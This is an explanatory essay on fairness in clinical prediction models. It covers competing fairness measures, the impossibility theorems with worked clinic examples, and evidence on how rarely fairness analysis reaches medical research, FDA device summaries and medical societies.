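# Fairness in machine learning for healthcare: the unresolved ethical questions and the case for deciding them jointly

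## How clinical models predict, and how their fairness is measured

Research on fairness in machine learning for healthcare examines whether predictive models in medicine serve some groups of patients worse than others, and what to do when they do. It usually studies clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will have an outcome, such as sepsis during a stay in intensive care or readmission within 30 days of going home. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals were using tools built on these models in 2023.

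Researchers assess fairness with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race, age or income. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, count more than two dozen definitions of fairness, most of them from outside medicine. Some of these definitions contradict each other mathematically, so a hospital that wants a fair model has to decide which kind of fairness it wants, and that decision is partly ethical.

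### From patient record to action

*Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as its running example. The developers of such an alert start from the records of past patients. Each record holds features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, earlier diagnoses) and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is whether the patient developed sepsis. Training fits a function that turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. For a new patient, the software applies this function to the current features and might return 0.30, a predicted risk of 30%.

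To act on predicted risks, the hospital sets a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which it flags a patient for action. If the threshold is 20%, a patient with a 30% risk of sepsis sets off the alert, a nurse or doctor comes to the bedside, and someone decides whether to order tests and start antibiotics. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who have sepsis but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and a measure called net benefit expresses that tradeoff as a number.

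Four counts compare the model's flags with who actually has the condition. Suppose 1,000 men pass through a clinic and 200 of them have the condition, a prevalence of 20%. The model flags 160 of those 200 (true positives) and misses 40 (false negatives). It also flags 80 of the 800 men without the condition (false positives) and does not flag the other 720 (true negatives).

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, which is 160 of 200, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients the model flags by mistake, which is 80 of 800, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick, which is 160 of 240, or about 67%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate divide by the number of sick or healthy patients, and nobody at the bedside knows yet who those are. Positive predictive value divides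 by the number of flagged patients, so a doctor looking at an alert can use it to judge how likely the alert is to be correct.

Calibration is a property of the risk scores themselves, before any threshold is applied. A model is calibrated if about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise at every other value. A model that gave every patient the clinic's average risk would be calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) state formally, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to be the best possible.

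Calibration is also hard to check once a model is in use. If staff treat the patients whom the model flags, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients suffer the outcome than the model predicted. The model then appears to overestimate risk, even if its predictions were right for untreated patients. Neher and Wolfson warn that if staff treat one group more readily than another, the model can look miscalibrated only for the group treated more readily. They propose comparing the predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The estimate combines a model of outcomes among untreated patients with a model of who receives treatment, and it is reliable in large samples if either model is correct.

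### Where unfairness can enter

Some unfairness arises before a model is fitted, from who is included in the data. Face2Gene, a program that recognises Down syndrome from photographs of faces, was 80% accurate for Caucasian patients and 36.8% accurate for African patients, a gap that Xu and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative training images. Unfairness can also come from measurement, because a model that uses a biased reading as a feature inherits its error. The same review reports that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients.

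The label can also be systematically wrong. One commercial program for selecting patients for extra care was trained to predict healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs, and it passed over Black patients on whom the health system had spent less. Applying a single threshold to two groups can produce quite different mixes of false positives and false negatives if their risks are distributed differently.

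In the last step, people act on the model's output. Gao and colleagues describe a system for marking suspicious areas on mammograms that had lower sensitivity for women aged 40 to 49 than for older women, so a clinician who relied on it would miss a larger share of cancers in the younger group. If it had also raised more false alarms for the younger women, clinicians might have learned to ignore it for them. Some patients have no access to such models. Software for reading CT scans requires a scanner, and fewer than 20% of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own.

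A gap in a model's performance is not by itself unfair. According to Neher and Wolfson, whether it harms anyone depends on its size, the patients it affects and how the hospital uses the score. Pfohl and colleagues go further and judge fairness by the effects of the policy that relies on the model, so even an accurate model can widen disparities. A fairness measure is a number that compares a model's outputs or performance across groups or individuals, and it is evidence about whether those effects are fair.

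### Three measures for groups

In the formulas below, Y is the patient's true state (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), S is the score, D is the flag (1 if the score exceeds the threshold) and G is the group. The vertical bar means "given".

Equal selection rates, also called independence or demographic parity, require the hospital to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

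The formula contains no Y, so it doesn't account for who is sick. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, so a flawless test for it would fail this measure. Gao and colleagues find that this is why the measure is rarely used in medicine. It has more appeal where the flag gives people something scarce, or where past records understate a group's needs. Feng, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare*, class it as a measure of equal allocation for these reasons.

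Equal error rates, also called separation or equalised odds, bring the patient's true state in:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, this requires equal sensitivity across groups, and for y = 0, an equal false positive rate. A perfect predictor always meets both requirements. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the measure, also proposed a weaker version called equal opportunity, which keeps only the y = 1 requirement. In their lending example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group. In medicine, Y = 1 usually stands for a disease rather than an advantage, but the parallel holds as long as being flagged brings sick patients the care they need. Equal opportunity suits tasks in which missed cases do the most harm, such as reading chest X-rays, where models under-diagnosed Hispanic women and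 other under-served groups. Researchers used the full measure for rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments because false alarms there also led to needless testing.

Calibration within groups demands that a given predicted risk match the observed frequency of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

A related criterion, sufficiency, requires only that the same score correspond to the same frequency in each group, even if that frequency is not s. The case for calibration is practical. If a score of 30% meant a true risk of 40% in one group and 20% in another, a doctor who found out would have good reason to treat patients with the same score differently according to their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives this as the reason for wanting calibration.

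Equal positive predictive value (predictive parity) is different from calibration. It requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1) to be the same in each group, and it depends on the threshold. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can fail it. Suppose a score is calibrated for both men and women, the threshold is 20%, and flagged patients have a predicted risk of either 30% or 70%. If the flagged men split evenly between the two values, their positive predictive value is 50%. If nine in ten of the flagged women are at 30% and one in ten at 70%, theirs is 34%, so a flagged woman is less likely than a flagged man to have the outcome.

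### Measures for individuals

Averages over a group can conceal unfairness to people within it. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, introduced, requires that people who are similar for the purposes of the task receive similar predictions. For any two patients i and j with features X, the distance between their scores may not exceed the distance between the patients:

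distance(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) ≤ distance(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The right-hand side is hard to specify because someone has to decide how similar two patients are, and medicine has no agreed way to do that.

Counterfactual fairness compares each patient with an imagined version of the same patient. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if the prediction for a person would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group:

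P(S with G set to a | X = x, G = a) = P(S with G set to b | X = x, G = a)

Setting G to b changes everything that group membership causes, so the calculation needs a causal model of how group membership affects the other features. People can reasonably disagree about that model, and the data alone are rarely enough to resolve the disagreement.

Withholding the sensitive attribute from the model does not work well, because other features carry much the same information (machine-learning models can infer race from medical images) and leaving the attribute out can itself do harm. Gao and colleagues report a case in colorectal cancer where self-reported family history was less reliably documented for Black participants. Including race as a predictor significantly improved the model's performance because it accounted for this difference in data quality.

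### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example tests 1,000 women as well as the 1,000 men. The condition is half as common among the women, with a prevalence of 10%, so 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes, so it is fair by the standard of equal error rates. The table shows the results, along with two attempts to match the women to the men on some other measure while keeping the women's sensitivity at 80%.

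| | Men | Women | Women, with predictive value matched to men's | Women, with selection rate matched to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sick and flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% | 12% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% | 67% | 33% |

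With equal error rates, the model flags 24% of men and 17% of women, with predictive values of about 67% and 47%. More than half of the flagged women are healthy, compared with a third of the flagged men. This gap comes from the lower rate of disease among women, not from a flaw in how the model treats them.

To raise the women's predictive value to 67% while keeping the 80 correct flags, the hospital must cut false flags from 90 to 40, which lowers the false positive rate to about 4.4%. A healthy man would then be more than twice as likely as a healthy woman to undergo needless tests, and the gap in selection rates would be wider. The hospital could not achieve this by moving the women's threshold. As Hardt and colleagues note, varying the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, the share of healthy patients the model does not flag. Cutting false alarms without missing more sick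 women would require a model that better distinguishes sick women from healthy ones.

Chouldechova gives the identity behind these numbers. Write p for prevalence, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting patients. In a group of N patients, there are (1 − FNR) × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives the identity. For the men, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. For the women, with the same predictive value and sensitivity, it is 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4%. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, only prevalence can vary on the right-hand side, so the false positive rate must vary with it.

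A developer can still choose which measure will be unequal. Chouldechova lists three options: unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal predictive values. The first can leave many sick patients in one group undetected. If the clinic required a false positive rate of 10% and a predictive value of 47% for both sexes, the model's sensitivity for men would have to drop from 80% to about 36%, and it would miss 129 of the 200 sick men.

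Her subject was criminal justice, where a commercial score called COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Each side was right about its own measure, which is possible when the rates differ this much.

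Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a related theorem for scores, without reference to a threshold. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Sick patients have the same average score in each group.
- Healthy patients have the same average score in each group.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same prevalence.

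In the clinic, 200 of every 1,000 men and 100 of every 1,000 women are sick. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y that of sick patients, with both averages the same for men and women. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of sick people in it, so 800x + 200y = 200 for the men and 900x + 100y = 100 for the women. Dividing the first equation by 200 and the second by 100 gives 4x + y = 1 and 9x + y = 1. Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every healthy patient scores 0 and every sick patient scores 1. If prevalence were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions.

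Equal selection also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates. Calibrated scores average 20% for the men and 10% for the women, so the averages cannot match. Whenever prevalence differs, equal error rates lead to unequal selection rates, unless the model is useless because it flags sick and healthy patients equally often.

Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to any method of estimating risk, including a panel of physicians, and not only to machine learning. Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. At least one of three things must be true of such a test: its risk estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, it gives non-carriers of one sex higher average scores than non-carriers of the other, or it gives carriers of one sex higher average scores than carriers of the other.

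Chouldechova's result has one more exception than Kleinberg's theorem. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the two were proved independently, and lists equal prevalence and the absence of false positives as exceptions to Chouldechova's result. A test that never flags a healthy person has a predictive value of 100% in every group, and it can also miss the same share of sick people in each, such as 20%. Such a test does not satisfy Kleinberg's conditions, because they also apply to unflagged patients. In the clinic, 40 of 840 unflagged men would be sick (4.8%), against 20 of 920 unflagged women (2.2%), so an all-clear would mean a different risk for each sex.

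### What the theorem does not show

Some pairs of fairness measures can be satisfied together even when prevalence differs between groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that groups can have equal sensitivity and equal predictive value if their false positive rates are allowed to differ, as in the third column of figures in the table. A hospital that cares mostly about missed cases and how often an alert is correct could therefore equalize both.

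The impossibility result also does not rule out near-equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of false negative rate, false positive rate and predictive value that become possible if the groups may differ by a small margin. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a prevalence gap below 20 points, they found a dense set of solutions. They also showed that when accuracy replaces predictive value, the feasible share of all combinations of the two error rates is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε², where γ is the tolerance and ε the prevalence gap. For a tolerance of 5 points and a gap of 20, this share is 75%.

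This finding corrects the more pessimistic readings of the theorem, but it helps medicine less than it might. Solutions were most plentiful when prevalence was near 50% and became scarcer when it was low, and many clinical outcomes are rare. In experiments on real data, there was no solution for an examination outcome with a prevalence of 4.3% among women and 10.7% among men. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, where prevalence was 90% among women and 45% among men, there was a solution only when the model was to select between 5% and 10% of the patients. The experiments also used known outcomes to search for suitable sets of people, so they do not show that anyone could train a model to find such a set from the features available beforehand.

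A tolerance of 5 percentage points can allow a large relative difference between groups when the rates being compared are low. Suppose that a better model for women flagged 80 of the sick and 49 of the healthy. The predictive value would be 62% for women and 67% for men, and the false positive rate would be 5.4% for women and 10% for men. All three measures would be within 5 points, but healthy men would still get false alarms at almost twice the rate of healthy women.

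Unequal error rates also don't prove that a model is defective. Pfohl and colleagues worked out how the best possible model would behave under different assumptions about how two populations differ. Suppose first that the disease presents identically in men and women but is more common in men. A model without access to the patient's sex then has equal error rates for both at any threshold, as in the clinic, but its scores are too low for men and too high for women. With sex added as a feature, the best model is calibrated for both, but its error rates become unequal. On that assumption, the clinic's error rates were equal because the developers had left out the patient's sex.

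Suppose instead that the same features carry the same risk in both sexes, and that men have more of the risk factors. The best model is then calibrated for both sexes without using sex, but its error rates will generally be unequal because more men are borderline or high-risk cases. In all six patterns of difference examined, the best model that could use group membership was calibrated within groups, but its accuracy did not guarantee equal error rates in any of them. This result assumes representative data. It can fail if patients' inclusion in the dataset depended on both their outcome and their group, and no one could detect this from the data alone.

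The theorem does not rank the measures. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. She leans towards accepting unequal predictive values in some cases, but she analyses only settings where a high score brings a harsher penalty and false positives are therefore the harm to avoid. In a hospital, a high score more often brings help, and a missed case may be the worse harm. Where one kind of error does far more harm than the other, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for calibrated scores that are balanced only for the people who could suffer the more harmful error. These would be the patients who have sepsis in the case of a sepsis alert, but might be the healthy patients in the case of a screening test that leads to surgery.

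## Has the meeting of fairness research and medicine been neglected?

Most fairness measures came from outside medicine, and several authors have complained that fairness research and medicine have had too little to do with each other. This complaint could mean that few people have studied the fairness of clinical models, or that many have done so without much contact with medical practice. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

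### Where the claim comes from

In October 2019, Kadija Ferryman and Marzyeh Ghassemi held a one-day meeting of researchers from computing, bioethics and medicine. The talks ranged from statistical constraints on heart-disease scores to the ethics of precision medicine. Ferryman and Ghassemi write in *Fairness in Machine Learning in Health* that academic interest in the topic was growing but that it still needed a research community. Ferryman told the meeting that the general movement for fair machine learning had helped, but that health needed particular attention.

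Five of the speakers later wrote a review with a sixth colleague, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021). They remark that there had been "less work at the intersection of health, ML, and fairness" than on fairness in general, citing three papers but giving no count. This is weak evidence of neglect, since it is an introductory remark by people who were trying to establish a field.

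Chen and colleagues found little work on how to apply the principles of bioethics that guide patient care, such as justice and avoiding harm, to building a model. They also point to neglect in disease research, which a count of fairness papers would miss. Sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, and cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients, are genetic disorders of similar severity, but the US National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis. If a disease gets little research, there may be no model to assess for fairness.

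Feng and colleagues repeated the complaint in their survey, last revised in November 2023, and called the intersection "nascent". But they also listed six earlier surveys of the same ground, which is a lot for a new subject. They objected to how these surveys divided the work. Some discussed fairness as an ethical matter without connecting it to measures or methods of mitigation, and another sorted the measures and methods without linking them strongly to the ethics of healthcare. Others kept to a narrow topic, such as medical imaging.

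### What the published studies cover

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, supply the count that earlier authors lacked. They searched five databases of medical and computing literature up to September 2024, found 11,133 different papers and kept 467. The share they kept does not measure neglect, because the search also returned papers from outside medicine and papers that were not about fairness. They also excluded reviews, commentaries and book chapters, where ethicists often publish, so the count reflects technical and empirical research better than ethical argument.

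The 467 papers are spread unevenly across medical fields. Nine fields had fewer than five papers each: otolaryngology, family medicine, immunology, anaesthesiology, haematology, rehabilitation medicine, rheumatology, oral health and occupational health. A shortage of AI in these fields does not fully explain the low counts. In dentistry, an earlier review had found around 200 studies of AI by 2020, but Liu and colleagues found only one study of its fairness.

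All 467 studies used records of past patients, and none followed new patients to see whether a fairer model led to fairer care. Two-thirds (308) analysed only public datasets. The reviewers counted 241 of these datasets, but 226 appeared in fewer than five papers, so most of the research that can be compared across papers relies on the other 15. One of the most popular is MIMIC, which holds intensive-care records from a single Boston hospital whose patients, as Chen and colleagues note, are largely white.

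The studies also tend to compare the same attributes. Race or ethnicity featured in 261 papers, sex or gender in 241 and age in 141, while religion and sexual orientation appeared in one paper each. These familiar attributes don't cover every way a medical model can go wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of MELD, a score that helps decide who receives a liver transplant. It relies partly on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women typically have lower creatinine than men, so a woman with kidney trouble can have a reading that looks healthy by the common standard. Her score then understates how urgently she needs a liver. Comparing results by sex could reveal the gap, but explaining it requires knowledge of creatinine.

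Of the 467 papers, 435 (93%) measured fairness between groups, and only 20 looked at fairness between individuals. Eighteen dealt with the distribution of resources, mostly how hospitals that train a model together should share the benefits. Few concerned vaccines or other physical resources that patients might compete for.

Of the 435 group studies, 346 compared some aspect of performance, such as sensitivity or accuracy, 134 compared selection rates, and only 14 (3%) examined calibration. This balance is odd for medicine because Pfohl and colleagues found performance gaps even in the best possible models, while such models should be calibrated. Whether a model uses the sensitive attribute as a feature affects both performance gaps and calibration, but only 62 of the 467 papers stated whether theirs did.

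More than half of the papers (267) tried to reduce unfairness as well as find it. Most of those changed how the model learned, and 31 adjusted its outputs afterwards. Liu and colleagues found few attempts to change the care around the model instead, for example by giving an extra test to patients whom it tends to under-diagnose.

Clinicians took an active part in 33 studies, or 7%. In 16 of these they judged the model's outputs, in 12 they took part in experiments on how doctors use a model's advice, and in only 5 they gave feedback that changed the model. These numbers may be somewhat low because they would leave out doctors who advised a team informally. Even so, Liu and colleagues conclude that clinicians usually join after others have chosen the label, the data and the measure.

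### Whether the two fields read each other

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, measured how often papers at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, cite medical journals. They used software to extract the references from all 515 papers published there from 2022 to 2024, then counted those to the 500 highest-ranked medical journals. Of 39,203 citations, 519 (1.32%) went to these journals. That is about one per paper, in reference lists that average 76 entries.

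The percentage is hard to interpret alone, because FAccT also covers hiring, policing, credit and much else, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi do not report what share of its citations goes to law or criminology. They also excluded general science journals, including *Science*, which published the best-known study of bias in a healthcare algorithm, about a program that predicted costs instead of needs. The distribution of the 519 citations is more informative. They were spread over 454 medical papers, only 47 of which were cited more than once and none more than five times, so the FAccT authors who do cite medicine have no common core of medical reading. *Nature Medicine* received the most citations, with 39, followed by three journals of digital health and medical informatics, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* received 19.

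Adibi and Sadatsafavi then checked whether medical societies had drawn on fairness research. They chose seven documents in which societies reconsidered the use of race in clinical equations for lung function, kidney function, heart disease, birth after a caesarean and bone fractures. They searched each document for citations to FAccT papers, papers from the main machine-learning conferences, the impossibility proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, and well-known work on biased healthcare algorithms. They found none, and no document used the vocabulary of fairness research.

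If there were any overlap, I would expect to find some here, because the societies were deciding whether a prediction model should include a sensitive attribute, which fairness researchers had debated for years.

However, seven documents on one subject are a small sample, and a reference list does not show what committee members had read or whom they had consulted. Medical researchers had also reached some of the same ideas independently. Before machine-learning researchers formalised the sufficiency criterion, researchers studying lung function were checking something close to it, whether a given score meant the same prognosis in each racial group.

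There is a good case against calling this research neglected. Researchers had published at least 467 empirical and technical studies by late 2024, not counting the surveys and commentaries that Liu and colleagues excluded. Many appeared in medical and health-informatics journals, so a count of FAccT papers would miss them. The remark by Chen and colleagues is therefore out of date about the amount of research, except in specialties such as dentistry and anaesthesiology. The complaint that fairness research and medicine are poorly connected still holds. Researchers can publish hundreds of studies of old records, few of which actively involve clinicians, while medical societies cite none of the underlying theory.

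### How much reaches practice

*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026), a survey from the Netherlands, gives some idea of what researchers do in their own projects. Its questionnaire was based on interviews with four experts and received 73 valid responses between February and August 2025. The respondents worked on machine learning for public health, mostly at universities, hospitals and government bodies.

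Only 10 of the 73 (14%) used fairness measures to assess bias. Far more used sensitivity analysis (67%), which means rerunning an analysis under different assumptions, or informal discussion (52%). Once a project was under way, 81% did little or no monitoring of fairness, and 72% did little or nothing to mitigate bias. Yet 44% reported gaps in accuracy.

These percentages describe only the people who answered the survey, not the whole profession. Altamirano and colleagues had no complete list of people in the field to sample from. They sent 105 personal invitations and also advertised on social media and at events, so the response rate is unknown. Even if the 73 respondents had been a random sample, the true share using fairness measures could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 23%. People interested in fairness were probably more likely to respond, and people tend to describe their own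 conduct favorably, so actual practice may be worse than the answers suggest. Public-health researchers in one wealthy country may also differ from companies that sell diagnostic software to hospitals.

Public records exist for those companies. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. They found that 95.5% of the summaries did not describe the demographic make-up of the patients in the study. Only 60 devices (8.7%) had results for separate groups of patients, and 17 of those had results by race or ethnicity.

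Reporting has improved since. Lin and colleagues found group results for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 on. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024. Data on patients' sex came with 43.5% of them, and data on race or ethnicity with 15.5%. The two teams coded the summaries differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In Japan, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, none of 20 approved products came with complete information on sex, age and ethnicity in tests of the software alone. Sixteen came with only the number of cases.

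Public summaries can make manufacturers look more careless than they are. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, reports that the FDA omits most of what companies submit from its public releases. A company may have compared its product's results by sex and race without the comparison becoming public. The comparison would reassure the regulator, but a hospital choosing between two products couldn't see it.

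Published studies have the same gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on patients. Of these studies, 392 reported how many patients belonged to different groups by sex, age or race, but only 77 also reported the product's performance in the same groups. Forty-five studies reported race or ethnicity, and 8 of those included results for each racial or ethnic group.

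Walston and colleagues also calculate how far a product's sensitivity for one group could fall below its overall sensitivity. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies, and 47% of the patients were women. At that sensitivity, the software would miss 16 of 100 sick patients. If 47 of the 100 were women and all 16 missed patients were among them, its sensitivity for women would be 66% (31 of 47). The software could in principle miss every sick patient in a group that makes up 14% of the total, as Asian patients did in a typical dataset. Nobody has shown that these worst cases occur, but the published average does not rule them out.

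Many studies are also too small to settle the question afterwards. Walston and colleagues estimate that checking a tuberculosis detector with a sensitivity near 90% requires about 139 infected patients of each sex, or about 2,800 patients in total if one in ten has the disease. One study with that prevalence had 1,232 patients, and 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small.

Prospective trials are even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to a registered trial. Nine of those trials had a subgroup analysis, and three had one by race or ethnicity. The researchers caution that the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see, so missing publications do not prove poor oversight.

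### Why the gap persists

Missing demographic records are an obvious cause. Canada and France do not record race or ethnicity in their national health databases, as Chen and colleagues point out, so researchers cannot use those databases to compare a model's performance across racial groups. In ophthalmology, *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 96 of 268 AI studies reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, with no steady improvement between 2020 and 2023.

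But missing records cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers often fail to use the records they have. Of the radiology studies that Walston and colleagues collected, 453 included both sexes, and 366 of these reported the number of men and women. Only 59 of the 366 gave results for each sex. The researchers in the other 307 studies also knew their patients' sex, though some may have had too few patients for a useful comparison.

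Convenience probably shapes the research too. A computer scientist can download a public dataset, test a new method on it and publish without meeting a clinician. Liu and colleagues observe that many technical papers use data this way, without a clear reason for the attributes they examine. The heavy use of public data is well documented, but nobody has tested whether it causes the neglect of particular specialties. Availability alone does not ensure that researchers use a dataset. Fairness researchers seldom use NHANES, a large and long-established US health survey, perhaps because it lacks some of the information they need.

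It is harder to judge whether separate journals and conferences are a cause. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that the separation exists, at least between FAccT and the medical societies, but it could be a result of other differences, since people who ask different questions naturally publish in different places.

A related suggestion is that the two fields misunderstand each other's terms. To a statistician, bias is a systematic error in an estimate, while Liu and colleagues define it as a systematic partiality that puts some people at a disadvantage. When Lin and colleagues write of a "bias assessment", they mean only that a company reported results for separate groups. "Discrimination" is even more confusing, because in clinical prediction it means the desirable ability to tell patients who will have the outcome from those who won't, while in law and ethics it is a wrong. None of these studies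 measured whether such confusion has held anyone back, though it plausibly could. The nearest evidence is that the seven medical-society documents contained no fairness vocabulary, and that authors so often conflated sex with gender, and race with ethnicity, that Liu and colleagues had to count each pair as one.

The Dutch survey gives some support to lack of training as an explanation. About half of the respondents (51%) said their organisation had no training programme on fairness, and none kept up with the subject through internal training. More than a third did not keep up with it at all. Altamirano and colleagues had too few respondents to test whether those with training did more about fairness, so the survey shows that training is rare among these researchers but not that it would help.

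Many authors blame a system that rewards accuracy and speed. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in start-ups care more about FDA clearance than about proof of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients do better. Most devices reach the US market by a route that requires only "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. This account is plausible, but Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure the effect of these incentives. Walston and colleagues tested one commercial explanation and found no sign that manufacturer-sponsored studies were less likely to include results by group, though their estimate was too imprecise to exclude a sizeable difference in either direction.

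Academic research also rewards accuracy. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Fairboard*, studied 18 programs for outlining brain tumours on scans, all from a series of competitions, and say the developers had prioritised overall performance. When they tested the programs on two sets of patients, the newer and more accurate ones also tended to perform more evenly from patient to patient, although none guaranteed it. Pursuing accuracy therefore need not work against fairness, even if fairness goes unmeasured. Researchers also seem willing to give up some accuracy. In the Dutch survey, 84% said they would accept a small or moderate loss for fairness, though a questionnaire answer doesn't commit them to doing so.

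The timing of the improvement in FDA summaries suggests that official expectations may matter more than attitudes. Lin and colleagues compared devices from before and after 2021 because the FDA made recommendations on transparency and bias monitoring that year, and reporting by group was nearly eight times as common afterwards. Their comparison cannot show that the recommendations caused the increase. But Walston and colleagues found no clear rise over time in the share of published studies with results by group, and regulators do not require companies to publish those studies.

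## The case for equal results across groups

A gap in performance between groups matters for fairness only if the groups have a claim to equal results. In diagnosis, the argument for such a claim is that a woman with pneumonia needs treatment as much as a man with pneumonia does. If a model misses 30% of sick women and 10% of sick men, the women are less likely to be treated, for a reason unrelated to how ill they are.

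Equal opportunity turns this argument into a rule by requiring equal sensitivity across groups. Hardt and colleagues also defended it on practical grounds, because outsiders can check it and it gives developers a reason to improve predictions for groups they might otherwise ignore.

### Who can check, and who pays

An outsider, such as a regulator or patients' organisation, can compare error rates across groups without seeing the inside of the model. They need to know each patient's group, whether the model flagged the patient, and the true outcome, but few manufacturers publish this data. Individual and counterfactual fairness are harder to enforce from outside because a developer can dispute the measure of similarity or the causal model.

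A fixed rule also puts the burden of justification on the developer. There are so many definitions of fairness that a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can probably find one that the model meets. If a regulator sets the rule beforehand, the developer has to close the gap between groups or explain it.

The incentive argument starts from a lender whose credit score predicts repayment poorly for one group. The lender's cheapest response is to refuse people in that group whose likelihood of repaying is unclear, including many who would have repaid. Equal opportunity rules this out, so the lender has to approve more of these uncertain applicants and loses money on bad loans until it can predict repayment better. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

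"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated how fairness rules would affect a lender's profit, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and an imaginary lender that profits when at least 82% of borrowers repay. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Equal opportunity, which requires applicants who would repay to qualify at the same rate in every group, earned 92.8%. Equal error rates earned 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Equal error rates reduced profit more than equal opportunity did because the lender could no longer profit from its more accurate predictions for white applicants.

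This argument is weaker in a hospital. The lender loses money on its own bad loans, but patients bear much of the harm from a false alarm, through worry and needless tests, and staff bear some of it, through wasted visits. The company that built the model loses money only if hospitals stop buying it.

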